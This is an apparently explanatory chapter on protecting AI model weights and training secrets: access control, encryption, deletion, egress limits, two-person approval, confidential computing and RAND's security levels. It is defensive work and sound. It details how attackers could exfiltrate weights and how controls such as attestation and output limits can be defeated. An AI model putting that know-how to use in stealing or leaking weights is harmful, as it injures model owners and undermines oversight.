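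Deleting a secret from the current version of a file doesn't help if an older version still contains it. Notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, can also expose secrets. Even if a notebook reads a key safely from an environment variable, printing the variable to check it saves the key with the results. The reliable repair is to deactivate the key first and then remove the copies. Almost half of Wiz's warnings never reached the company concerned or got no reply, so companies also need a contact address that someone checks.

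In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, which contained users' chats, secret keys and the names of internal folders. Outsiders could have read and changed the database. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz found it "within minutes" of starting to look.

Wiz says it ran no queries more intrusive than listing the database's contents, and it reported no access to weights. The keys and folder names might have led an attacker further into DeepSeek's systems, and some configurations of the database software would have allowed access to files on the server, but neither possibility shows that an attacker could have reached checkpoints. The logs came from running services rather than from training. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its best-known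 model, R1, so a thief would have gained most from unreleased models or users' conversations. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

### Can measurements reveal the weights?

The measurements that a training run ordinarily logs are far too small to contain a large model. A run that records ten 4-byte measurements at each of 100,000 steps produces 4 MB, while the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 GB, or 35,000 times as much. Recording the gradient's norm (its size) for each of 560 matrices at each step would produce 224 MB, and the weights would still be 625 times larger.

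The measurements also discard the information that a thief would need. The norm of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Gradients of (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a norm of 5, although they would change the weights in different ways. A loss value is even less specific, since it averages the model's errors over thousands or millions of tokens. Detailed measurements from a long run could take up more space than a small adapter's 17 MB, so file size alone doesn't show whether they could reveal the weights. They would still lack the gradients' directions, and no published attack appears to have rebuilt weights from such a record.

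Some tracker pages contain weights. A histogram only shows how many weights fall within each range, but TensorBoard's embedding viewer needs the actual values. In a 70-billion-weight model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers per token, the full embedding table has about a billion weights, or 1.5% of the model.

Measurements reveal much more about the training method. A sudden drop in the loss together with a lower learning rate shows when the team began the final stage of training. Spikes and restarts show which settings failed. A competitor that sees runs of several sizes can plot their final loss against the computing power used and estimate whether a larger run would be worth the money. A frontier developer may therefore want to restrict access to its loss curves for commercial reasons, whereas a hospital fine-tuning a public model would lose little if a stranger saw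 its curves.

### Cleaning records and keeping evidence

Secrets should never reach the log, because a tracker or backup may copy the log within seconds. A filter can replace known secrets before the program writes each line, but filters miss unfamiliar formats. Wiz found that common scanners often overlook keys for AI services, including Weights & Biases. Printing only a short list of approved settings is safer than printing everything and trying to remove the secrets.

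Investigators still need to know which key a job used. An Amazon access key consists of an identifier and a secret, so the log can keep the identifier, which grants no access by itself, and omit the secret. For a signed link, logging the file name and expiry time is enough.

Permission to see a loss curve shouldn't include permission to download the model. A team can store checkpoints outside the tracker and record only their location in it. MLflow can also run separate servers for measurements and files. This option is mainly meant to spread the load, but if each server has its own login, a team could open the measurement server to a whole department and limit the file server to the people who work on the model. If some experiments are confidential, the team would also need to change the default permission on the measurement server.

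Crash dumps can stay off during normal training. Setting the user's dump size limit to zero may not be enough to disable them, because many systems pass dumps to a collecting program with its own settings. When engineers need a dump, they can turn dumps on for a single process and save the file to a restricted local folder instead of the shared file system. Developers can also tell Linux to leave parts of memory out of the dump, such as the buffers that hold shards. Instead of sending a supplier the whole dump, an engineer can often extract the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time of the crash, and send only that text.

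Debugging files and dumps should expire within days of the fix. A setting called "retention" may not delete anything, so administrators have to check what it does. For example, MLflow's retention setting for traces (detailed records of a program's steps) moves old traces from the database to an archive where users can still read them.

Short retention can seriously hamper an investigation if it also covers the records of who read which files. Fireworks AI added incomplete models to its list of affected data 34 days after discovering the misuse of its credentials. By then, a 30-day limit would have deleted the records from the day of the discovery. Microsoft's link to 38 TB of data was public for almost three years, so even a year of records would have covered only part of the exposure.

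The team can keep access records for longer because they don't need to contain secrets or weights. If each record takes 500 bytes, a million file reads a day produce about 180 GB a year, less than a fifth of one full checkpoint of Mara's model. The records still need protection because they list file names and show when people work. The storage system should send them to a separate account that training jobs can't read or alter, so an intruder who takes over a job can't erase the evidence. If the team suspects an intrusion, it should also stop deleting training logs and dumps, even those that contain keys, and restrict access to the investigators.

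## Access control, encryption and deletion for checkpoints

Suppose Mara's team of five sets up a stricter system for `run7`, which fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 64 shared GPUs. The run saves 100 full checkpoints of 980 GB each to the bucket `models`. The cluster's scheduler starts the jobs, and a separate key service holds the encryption keys. The team wants each job to have access only to the files it needs, and wants old checkpoints deleted once they are no longer needed.

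### An identity for each run

A job that runs under Mara's account can open everything she can, including her other models. The stricter system gives `run7` its own identity. *SciTokens* (Withers, Brown and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for scientific computing. Its tokens list the specific permissions a job needs, whereas older credentials let the job impersonate its user.

Mara first has to prove who she is. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on a British supercomputer, describes plans for users to log in through their own institution and receive a signed certificate for SSH, the usual way to reach a remote machine. The certificate can expire, unlike an ordinary SSH key stored on a laptop. When Mara submits `run7`, the scheduler records its owner, base model, output folder and end date. It then gives every process a short-lived token for that folder and renews the token while the job runs.

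The IceCube physics project's scheduler copied a short-lived storage token to each running GPU job and automatically renewed it as needed, according to *IceCube experience using XRootD-based Origins with GPU workflows in PNRP* (2023). But in the published configuration, every token gave read and write access to the whole production folder. A stolen token would have exposed other jobs' files until it expired, so even short-lived tokens need a narrow scope.

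In *Addressing tokens dynamic generation, propagation, storage and renewal*, Coimbra and Mambelli (2025) describe their software for sending scientific jobs to many computing centres. It creates credentials at run time, each limited to a particular centre and duration. They note that preparing credentials in advance becomes difficult with hundreds of centres. A team with hundreds of training runs would have the same problem.

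*How to implement SaaS tenant isolation with ABAC and AWS IAM* describes a way to avoid writing a new role for each run. All jobs share one role, but each session carries a tag such as `run7`. The permission rule inserts the tag into the path, so the session can read only `models/run7/` and decrypt only with a key that has the same tag. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, designed this for companies that store many customers' data together, but it suits training runs equally well. Only the scheduler should be able to set the tag, or a job could label itself `run8`. The path also needs the slash after the tag, because a rule for `run7*` would also match `run70`.

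The team also has to choose how long a token lasts. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which stores data from particle physics experiments, recommends 20 minutes for access tokens and allows 5 minutes to 6 hours (WLCG, 2020). If the scheduler renews each token halfway through its lifetime, a 20-minute token leaves ten minutes to repair a broken token service before saves start to fail, while a 6-hour token leaves three hours. For a run that saves once an hour, a lifetime of an hour or two seems a reasonable compromise.

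Short token lifetimes protect better against later reuse than against immediate theft. A thief can copy the 16-bit weights at one gigabit per second in 19 minutes, just within the life of a 20-minute token. An intruder who controls the job can also keep collecting new tokens. The storage system should therefore accept these tokens only from the cluster's own network addresses. Limits on outgoing data can slow a thief inside the cluster.

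### Permissions for jobs and people

| Role | List | Read | Create | Overwrite or delete | Decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | `run7` only | `run7` and the base model | In `run7` | No | `run7` |
| Evaluation job | No | 16-bit weights of one named checkpoint | Scores, in another folder | No | That copy only |
| Clean-up service | All runs | No | No | Expired checkpoints | No |
| Backup service | Selected files | Encrypted files | In the backup | No | No |
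| Researcher | The inventory | Scores and measurements | No | No | No |
| Storage administrator | Everything | Encrypted files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Key administrator | Keys only | No | Keys only | Keys only | No |

The training job needs to list and read its own folder so that it can find the latest checkpoint after a crash. It doesn't need access to other runs. An evaluation job receives the exact name of its checkpoint, so it doesn't need to list anything. AWS describes a rule that allows a read only when a tag on the file matches a tag on the session, which could limit the evaluation job to that checkpoint. The training job must not be able to change these tags, or it could give others access to its files.

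Researchers should have no standing access to the raw files. When a researcher needs to inspect some weights, a colleague approves a session that covers one checkpoint and ends after a few hours. Maginative reports that OpenAI has required several people to approve access to its unreleased weights. The storage administrator and the key administrator should be different people, because someone with both roles could read everything. A key administrator could also change the rules to let herself decrypt files, so such changes need a second person's approval.

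Letting a job create files but not overwrite them protects earlier checkpoints if the job is faulty or compromised. For the physics grid's storage tokens, WLCG (2021) lists a "create" permission that allows new files but no overwriting, and a separate "modify" permission that also allows deletion. ATLAS, an experiment at the physics laboratory CERN, wants very few services to have the "modify" permission.

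WLCG points out in a discussion of the storage permissions that a job with create-only access can't remove a partly transferred file and must use a new name to retry. Mara's job could save its second attempt as `step_410_try2` and write a small "complete" file once all 64 shards have arrived. The clean-up service would later remove folders without that file.

CERN's *User / group managed storage areas* notes that ordinary group permissions have no create-only option, so they can't limit the damage from rogue jobs or stolen tokens. In Linux folders on a shared file system, an account that can add files can normally delete them too. A team that has to save checkpoints there can use a small service, running under another account, to take ownership of each one when it's finished.

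### Encryption and its keys

Encryption at rest makes files on disk unreadable without a key. The team encrypts `run7`'s checkpoints with a random data key used only for that run, and encrypts (wraps) the data key with a master key. A save then works as follows.

1. When the run starts, the key service creates the data key and returns it in plain and wrapped form.
2. The job keeps the plain key in memory and stores the wrapped key beside the checkpoints.
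3. Each process encrypts its shard in main memory and sends the result to the bucket.
4. After a crash, the restarted job sends the wrapped key to the key service, which checks the job's identity and returns the plain key.

The master key never leaves the key service, which only has to process a 32-byte data key instead of 980 GB of data. Because the run's data key decrypts all its checkpoints, the 16-bit copy for evaluation has its own data key.

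The third step is client-side encryption, in which the job encrypts the data before the storage system receives it. Many storage systems can instead encrypt files as they arrive, with keys they hold or request from a key service. This is easier to set up but protects against fewer threats.

| Threat | Storage encrypts with its own keys | Storage encrypts with keys from a separate service | Job encrypts before writing |
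|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen disk | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Storage administrator | Exposed | Partly protected, because the server handles unencrypted data | Protected, unless the administrator can reach the job or its keys |
| Bucket open to the public | Exposed | Protected from readers who can't decrypt | Protected |
| Leaked signed link | Exposed | Exposed if the signer could decrypt | Protected |
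| Compromised job that can decrypt | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

A Microsoft link exposed 38 TB of data, including private files and secret keys stored in the same account. Client-side encryption would have made most of the private files useless to a stranger, unless the decryption keys had been among those secret keys.

Access control, encryption and deletion don't protect the weights from a compromised job that can decrypt them. The job needs the unencrypted weights to train, so malicious code in one of its libraries can read them from memory or request the key from the key service. Using a separate key for each run limits the loss to the compromised run and its base model. The key service's records may also show an unusual request.

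Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in memory too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, presents this as protection against attackers who have already broken into the servers. It doesn't help if malicious code is part of the protected program, as a bad library in Mara's training code would be.

### What encryption costs

The best measurements for encrypted weight files come from *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025). It extends Safetensors, a common file format for model weights, so that each tensor (a block of numbers, such as a matrix) has its own data key, which is encrypted with a master key. In tests on six models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, encryption added very little to file size (178 KB for the largest model) but made saving and loading slower.

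| 32-billion-weight model, PyTorch | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Time to save | 77 s | 150 s |
| Peak memory while saving | 125,000 MiB | 188,000 MiB |
| Time to load | 1.6 s | 95 s |

The slowdown in the loading result is misleading because the unencrypted file was probably already in memory. The test machine's single hard disk could not have delivered about 65 GB in 1.6 seconds. With NumPy, another Python library, encryption increased loading time from 41 to 95 seconds.

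Saving one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.21 seconds longer with encryption. Copying data in memory accounted for 78% of the extra time, and encryption itself for 22%. Better software could avoid some of that copying.

No published test appears to cover encrypted optimizer files, but these figures allow an estimate of the delay. Each of Mara's 64 processes must encrypt a 15.3 GB shard. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives 13.9 GB per second as the limit for one processor core, and at that rate a shard takes 1.1 seconds. At the speed of Zhu and colleagues' prototype, encryption adds about 10 seconds. Even if training stopped for all 10 seconds at every hourly save, the run would lose less than 0.3% of its time. Memory could be a bigger problem, because a second copy of every shard would use 122.5 GB on each eight-GPU machine.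 Encrypting each shard in small blocks avoids the need for a full second copy.

Zhu and colleagues also let users encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random 10% made saving a model with 8 billion weights take about 5% longer. Partial encryption makes sense when the private part is an adapter and the rest is a public model. After full fine-tuning, though, it would leave much of what the team had added unencrypted. Their format also leaves tensor names and shapes readable, which reveals the architecture.

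Keeping data encrypted during use slows training more. Asad and Grunseid compared the same eight-GPU machine with and without this protection, and found that it slowed training by 10–13% in 16-bit precision. With 8-bit calculations, each step took 24% longer. They work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they measured speed but didn't test security. They also used only one machine, while Mara's run needs eight. The protection blocked the fast direct route between GPUs in different machines. Older results showed larger slowdowns for jobs that moved data between the GPU and main memory during training. *PipeLLM* (2024) reported that fine-tuning lost 14% of its speed on a model with 13 billion weights and 36% on one with 30 billion.

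### How many checkpoints to keep

The 100 full checkpoints of `run7` take up 98 TB. With a replica in another bucket and a backup, the total is 294 TB. The team needs only a few checkpoints to recover from a crash, plus some older ones in case a hardware fault has silently damaged the newest.

Suppose a team keeps the three latest full checkpoints and two older ones that have passed a test. It also keeps the 16-bit weights from ten points in the run for comparison. When the run has finished and nobody intends to resume it, the team deletes the full checkpoints, including the optimizer files.

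| Policy | Full checkpoints | Separate 16-bit copies | One location | Three locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 0 | 98 TB | 294 TB |
| During the run | 5 | 10 | 6.3 TB | 18.9 TB |
| After the run | 0 | 10 | 1.4 TB | 4.2 TB |

The stored volume falls by 98.6%, but the gain in security is smaller because a thief needs only one good copy. Each full checkpoint contains the weights twice, so the number of complete sets across the three locations falls from 600 to 30, or by 95%. A team that may want to fine-tune the model further should also keep the final master weights, which take up 280 GB.

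The clean-up service should delete an old checkpoint only after a test job has loaded a newer one successfully. Otherwise, it could delete the last good checkpoint after a series of damaged saves. The team also has to account for copies that remain after the deletion.

- A snapshot keeps a deleted file until the snapshot itself expires.
- A bucket with versioning turned on keeps the old version and only hides it from normal listings.
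- Amazon's replication between buckets doesn't pass on deletions by default, so the replica needs its own expiry rule.
- If a backup system keeps deleted files for 90 days, a checkpoint deleted on 1 June can survive until 30 August.

Leaving intermediate checkpoints out of the backup is the simplest way to shorten this list. They exist to restart a run after a crash, and the replica already protects against losing the main copy. Decrypted working copies on the machines also need to be wiped between jobs.

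### Deletion by destroying keys

A team that has encrypted every copy of a checkpoint can make them all unreadable at once by destroying the key. This works even on copies it has forgotten or can't reach, such as those in old snapshots. The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the American standards institute NIST, calls this method cryptographic erase and says it typically takes a fraction of a second. For cloud storage, where customers can't reach the physical disks, it may be the only thorough method available.

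NIST sets conditions for deleting data by destroying its encryption key. The data must have been encrypted before it reached the storage, and the owner must destroy every copy of the key, including backups. Destroying a wrapping key, which encrypts the data keys, also works if the data keys exist only in wrapped form. NIST advises against relying on this method if sensitive data was stored before encryption was turned on, because the disk may still hold the unencrypted version.

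The wrapped data key for `run7` sits beside the checkpoints, so snapshots and backups have copied it too. Mara can't find and delete all those copies, but she can make them useless by destroying the master key. If 40 runs shared that master key, destroying it would also make the other 39 runs' checkpoints unreadable. A separate master key for each run avoids this, though AWS limits the number of keys available in each region.

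Before deleting the key, the team must re-encrypt anything from `run7` that it wants to keep, such as the final weights, under another key. It also has to end every job that still holds the plain data key in memory. Because a mistake would be permanent, Amazon's key service makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it destroys a key. Nobody can use the key during that time, but an administrator can cancel the deletion.

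Cloud customers also depend on the provider to destroy its own copies of the key. According to NIST (2025), the final version of the guidelines (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device are potentially acceptable. A cautious team would also delete the encrypted files, so that less data remains that a surviving copy of the key could decrypt.

### Noticing misuse

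The team can recognise an unexpected copy only if it knows which copies should exist. Its inventory lists each file's run, location, size, encryption key, owner and expiry date. A weekly job compares this list with the contents of the bucket and the project folders. If a 140 GB file isn't on the list, someone has to find out why, though it may be a colleague's harmless test copy.

Access records show who used the files if the team has turned on logging for individual reads. The narrow roles make these records easier to interpret. The training job never needs to list all buckets, so even one attempt to do so is suspicious. Morrow and colleagues found that the Qubole intruder listed the buckets before downloading anything, and also listed encryption keys and read the rules for using them.

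A session's name in the log is weak evidence of who used the session. AWS recommends a unique name for each session, but the program that requests the session chooses the name. The Qubole intruder used names such as `quiam-enum`, but an intruder who wanted to hide could have copied a normal one. The team should also check the network address and compare the session's time with the scheduler's record of when the job ran.

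Decoys can reveal an intruder who is looking around. The team could create a folder called `run8_final` containing a 17 MB file of random numbers that looks like an adapter. No job needs this file, so the storage system can send an alert whenever someone reads it. A decoy access key with no permissions can similarly trigger an alert when someone tries to use it. The Qubole intruder used a tool that automatically tested any keys it found, so a decoy key would have revealed the intruder.

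Decoy keys and files don't catch every theft. Some scanning tools can recognise common types of decoy key without using them, and a compromised training job that copies only its own checkpoints never touches a decoy file. Backup software reads everything it can reach, including decoys, so the team has to exclude its account from the alert and monitor that account another way.

### After an exposure

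If Mara discovers that an outsider has used the identity of `run7`, the order of her next steps matters.

1. She suspends the automatic deletion of logs and snapshots, which takes a minute and preserves the evidence.
2. She closes the bucket to that identity, cancels its current sessions and disables the master key. Blocking only new sessions would leave the intruder's existing one active.
3. She pauses the training job, because it still has the plain data key in memory, and cuts its machines off from the network without switching them off. With hourly saves, this loses 32 GPU-hours of work on average.
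4. The team uses the inventory and the access records to establish which files the intruder could read and which ones they did read.
5. It replaces every credential that appeared in those files, then encrypts the remaining checkpoints with new data keys. Wrapping the old data key again would not help if the intruder already had it.
6. It tells the people affected, and says which records support its conclusions and which records are missing.

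Mara disables the master key instead of destroying it because investigators may need to open the files. Destroying it later makes sense if someone has taken encrypted checkpoints but not the key, because the stolen files then stay unreadable.

The owner can't revoke model weights once a thief has them unencrypted. A stolen access key can be revoked because a server checks it on every use and can start refusing it, but stolen weights run on the thief's own machine without any such check. Deleting the original or releasing a better model has no effect on the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

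The owner can still ask websites to remove the files and take legal action against companies that use them. A watermark (a hidden pattern in the weights or the model's behaviour) may help prove where a copy came from, but as Zhu and colleagues note, it can't stop anyone from using the copy. If the model was trained on private records, the team should also assume the thief may try to recover some of them, and should decide whether to warn the people concerned.

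### Do these controls slow research?

Researchers have good reason to worry about this. OpenAI reported great cost and delays when it tightened security in its research environments in 2026, although it was also isolating its AI agents, which Mara's team may not need to do. Withers and colleagues describe how expired or mismatched credentials make scientific jobs fail, and scientists then have to diagnose the problem and rerun them. If a token failed at 10 p.m. and nobody noticed until 8 a.m., Mara's 64 GPUs would lose 640 GPU-hours.

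People also work around controls that get in their way, as when they run `chmod 777` on shared clusters. A team that removes direct access to checkpoints without offering another way to inspect them should expect people to keep private copies in their home folders, which would be worse than the access it removed.

Experience in scientific computing suggests that automation avoids much of the trouble. IceCube's users did not have to renew tokens by hand, and per-run identities can work the same way once built. Many tasks, such as comparing two checkpoints' test scores, don't require the raw files. Research into a model's inner workings is harder to accommodate, but researchers could do it in an approved session on the cluster that can read the weights and has no general internet access.

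Large developers have accepted some of the inconvenience. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI employees can open only the projects they are specifically cleared for. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload and moved safety research to the new environments first. Neither account measures how much research time the controls take up, and no published study appears to measure this for a small fine-tuning team.

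Mara's team could introduce the controls in a similar order. Separate run identities and expiry rules can come first because they need little daily attention. Client-side encryption can wait until the team has tested that it can restore a checkpoint, because losing the key would destroy the run's work, just as a disk failure would. If something fails at night, the engineer on duty should be able to open one checkpoint for an hour without a second person's approval. The system would alert the whole team immediately, and a colleague would review the access the next morning.

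## Limits on copying, isolated hardware and published security standards

An intruder who can read a checkpoint still has to move it out of the network, which takes time because the file is large. The owner can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave. The owner can also require a second person's approval before anyone reads the weights, or train on hardware that hides the model from the people who run the machines.

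### How long a model takes to leave

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. At 100 megabits (12.5 MB) per second, the 16-bit weights of a model with 70 billion weights leave in

140,000 MB ÷ 12.5 MB per second = 11,200 seconds,

or about 3 hours. A data centre would find this limit tight, yet an intruder could still copy the whole model overnight. A much stricter limit of 1 GB a day gives very different results.

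| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 980 GB | 22 hours | 980 days |
| 16-bit weights | 140 GB | 3 hours | 140 days |
| The same weights cut to 4 bits | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 35 days |
| A large adapter | 100 MB | 8 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| A small adapter | 17 MB | 1.4 seconds | 24 minutes |

The last column assumes that the system spreads the daily gigabyte evenly over 24 hours. If it only limits the day's total, an attacker can copy out either adapter within seconds.

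A limit on copying is only useful if someone notices the theft before it finishes. Fireworks AI took three days to warn Uber about its breach. In that time, an attacker could copy 3.2 TB at 100 megabits per second, but a limit of 1 GB a day would allow only 3 GB, or about 2% of the 16-bit weights. Strict limits therefore suit large models trained from scratch but do almost nothing for adapters.

Compression makes limits on copying less effective. RAND advises owners to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight, because models still perform decently in that form. Many large models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which are used for each token, and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous alone. RAND therefore recommends treating a model as at least ten times smaller than its size in memory. For the 70-billion-weight model, that means 14 GB, which a thief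 could copy in two weeks at 1 GB a day.

If the model was fine-tuned from a public one, the secret part may be smaller still. In Yu and colleagues' most extreme test, 1% of the changes made by fine-tuning was enough. For the 70-billion-weight model, that would be about 1.4 GB in 16-bit form, which an attacker could copy out in a day and a half. No known theft has used this method, and it doesn't work for every model. Even so, an owner setting a limit for a fine-tuned model should start nearer 1 GB than 140 GB.

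RAND's examples assume models of a terabyte or more, so a team with a smaller model can't simply adopt their numbers. In one example, researchers run any code they like on a server that returns at most 400 KB an hour. That adds up to 3.5 GB a year, which is 0.35% of a one-terabyte model but a tenth of the 35 GB 4-bit copy in the table. At that rate, the small adapter could be copied out in under two days. In another example, perhaps 50 approved researchers each get 1 GB of output a month. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but 50 working together could remove the 4-bit copy in about three weeks.

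### Checkpoints that have to travel

Most of what people need from a training run, such as measurements and test scores, is small, but checkpoints are large. Sending a 980 GB checkpoint to a second site every hour takes 2.2 gigabits per second, 22 times the looser limit in the table. If the operator raises the limit for the whole network to allow this, an intruder can use the extra capacity too.

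It is safer to connect the two sites with a dedicated link and strictly limit all other outbound traffic from both. The second site then needs the same protection as the first. Copying a checkpoint to a cloud bucket can defeat the limit entirely, because it leaves the cluster by an approved route and an intruder with the bucket key can then download it from the cloud at full speed.

For occasional transfers, such as setting up a new data centre, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each transfer for a fixed number of copies. The system should also record each copy.

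The limit has to apply to the total across all outgoing connections, because ten connections limited to 1 GB a day each would together allow 10 GB. It also has to hold against an intruder with administrator rights, who could change a software setting. At its higher security levels, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with low-bandwidth cables. It also suggests running software that constantly tries to send data out from inside the protected network, so that the security team finds gaps before an intruder does.

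RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different cases. The limits can delay theft by months at a laboratory with a terabyte model and one main training site, but they would disrupt the business of a company that sends thousands of small adapters to customers and give it almost no protection.

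### Approval by two people

Mara's team already requires a colleague's approval before a researcher opens a checkpoint of `run7`. Anthropic published non-binding plans for a similar procedure in October 2024. Access to weights would be temporary and as narrow as possible, and it would require a hardware device, a justification and an employee's approval.

The benefit is easy to estimate. If each of the five people on Mara's team has a 1% chance per year of turning malicious or losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. The chance that at least two do is 0.1%, about fifty times smaller. This assumes the failures are independent, but one convincing phishing message, or one flaw in the laptops they all use, could give an intruder two accounts at once.

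Under RAND's fourth security level, changes to the code that controls access to the weights can't take effect for at least 24 hours. This gives other staff a day to notice if an intruder with two stolen accounts uses one to propose a change and the other to approve it.

Requiring approval to open checkpoints also achieves little if one person can change the training code, because that code already reads the weights. From its third security level upwards, RAND calls for at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, with no bypasses such as forcing a change through or editing the files directly. Researchers who change training code every day would find this much more burdensome than occasionally asking to open a checkpoint.

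RAND would let researchers run unreviewed code on the weights if the surrounding system strictly caps how much data can leave it. It would also let them work freely in an isolated room with no network connection and no way to bring storage devices in or out. Otherwise, they would have to use functions that the security team has checked. Researchers can still extract the weights through a checked function if it lets them choose any formula for the model's error and see the results.

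At this level, RAND also suggests that at most 100 people have output-limited access, 50 have access to an isolated network and 20 can make copies. These limits would suit a large developer, and a small team can set much lower ones. Sensitive actions must also wait for a security review, so the night-time exception for Mara's engineer on duty would not meet the standard.

### Hiding the model from the machine's operator

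Confidential computing protects a checkpoint even while the job is using it. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the host's operating system and administrators can't read.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for its GPUs with the H100. The host's processor encrypts the main memory of a protected virtual machine, and the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. Data in the GPU's own memory is not encrypted, but the hardware blocks outside attempts to read it. GPUs in the later Blackwell generation can also encrypt traffic on the direct links between them.

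Before the machine receives a decryption key, it has to prove that the protection is on. This is called attestation.

1. At start-up, the processor and the GPU calculate a fingerprint of the software they have loaded.
2. The key service sends a new random number, so that the machine can't answer with an old report.
3. The processor and the GPU sign the fingerprints and the random number with secret keys tied to the chips.
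4. The key service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, and the fingerprints against a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the data key so that only this protected area can open it.

A modified virtual machine would fail this check, but approved software with malicious code hidden in it would pass.

RAND's rules for confidential computing fit a finished model better than one in training. RAND wants the protected area to run only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers but never its weights. A training job must output weights whenever it saves a checkpoint. It could encrypt each checkpoint inside the protected area, and the key service could release the key only to machines that pass the same check. But every change to the training code changes the code's fingerprint, so a team that edits its code daily needs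 a new approval each day. The team could leave experimental code out of the approved list and use confidential computing only for long runs with stable code.

Support for many linked processors is improving but incomplete. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10–13% on a single machine. Mara's run needs eight machines, so her slowdown would probably be greater. There seem to be no published measurements for runs on thousands of GPUs.

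Physical access is the main weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recovered secret attestation keys. They also showed that an attacker could make a machine pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running the workload unprotected. A key service that relied on the result would release the decryption key.

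The attack required access to the inside of the server, and the manufacturers don't claim that the technology stops physical attacks of this kind. RAND had already pointed out in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs lacked protection against physical attacks, and it made such protection a condition for relying on the technology. Confidential computing therefore helps most against remote intruders and other tenants, and less if Mara rents machines from a company she doesn't trust, because that company's staff can open the servers.

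### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to reach a model's weights, from exposed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. RAND proposed one security level for each class, and each level includes the measures of the levels before it. The budgets and times below are the most that RAND assigns to a single operation.

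| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of training and research |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with $1,000 and several days | Access only for relevant groups, with a log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers with $10,000 and several weeks | Weights only on servers, with a block on stray copies or regular searches for them |
| SL3 | Criminal groups with $1 million and several months, and insiders | A few central stores, dedicated machines, two-person approval |
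| SL4 | Most state operations, with $10 million and a year | Hardware limits on all output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the strongest states, with $1 billion and several years | An isolated network for training and for research that needs direct access to weights |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for shared clusters. At SL3, machines that store weights can't also run less secure work or serve other organisations. A university cluster that runs several laboratories' jobs on the same machines therefore can't reach SL3, however carefully its users set their file permissions. RAND also expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. Mara's team could adopt individual SL3 measures, such as two-person approval, but couldn't claim to meet SL3.

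At SL4, the output limit covers every connection between the protected machines and the outside. The suggested total is 5% of the model's size per year. For 140 GB of weights, that is 7 GB a year, or 19 MB a day. An attacker could still copy out a 17 MB adapter in less than a day.

At SL5, exports are rare, and people physically carry the approved ones out on small storage devices after several others have reviewed the contents. No more than 50 GB may leave in a month. That is a small part of a large frontier model, but a 4-bit copy of Mara's model would need only 35 GB, so she would have to set a lower limit.

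Isolation slows ordinary training work. Staff can't connect an outside device to diagnose a fault, even if the system is down. They also have to bring in training data and software updates, and these can carry malicious code. RAND includes digital access to isolated networks among its 38 attack routes because attackers have gained such access before.

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels but diverged widely on the higher ones. Some believed SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels summarize expert judgement from about thirty interviews and a review of past attacks. Nobody has tested them by measuring how often attackers get through at each level, and RAND doesn't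 present them as a compliance standard.

### Secrets too small for an egress limit

Egress limits can't protect the training recipe. At RAND's limit of 400 KB an hour, copying out a 5 KB settings file would take 45 seconds, and an employee could also memorize its contents.

In their 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain training methods, most of them taken from the earlier report. The six additions include questioning employees in casual conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts they consulted were most worried about leaks through people. They rated several routes, such as exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, as feasible even for amateurs.

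The later report defines five levels of its own, which add to the protection of the weights. A developer might choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods. From the second level upwards, the main principle is to divide information so that fewer people know the complete method. For a training cluster, this means treating loss curves, settings files and failed experiments as separate secrets, each with a shorter access list than a general project folder.

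Internal AI tools can undo these divisions. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal part of a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The assistant should have only the permissions of the person using it. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't prevent this kind of leak, because the secret can reach the employee without leaving the company's network.

### What the developers have promised

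In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. It does not commit to meeting that recommendation regardless of what other developers do.

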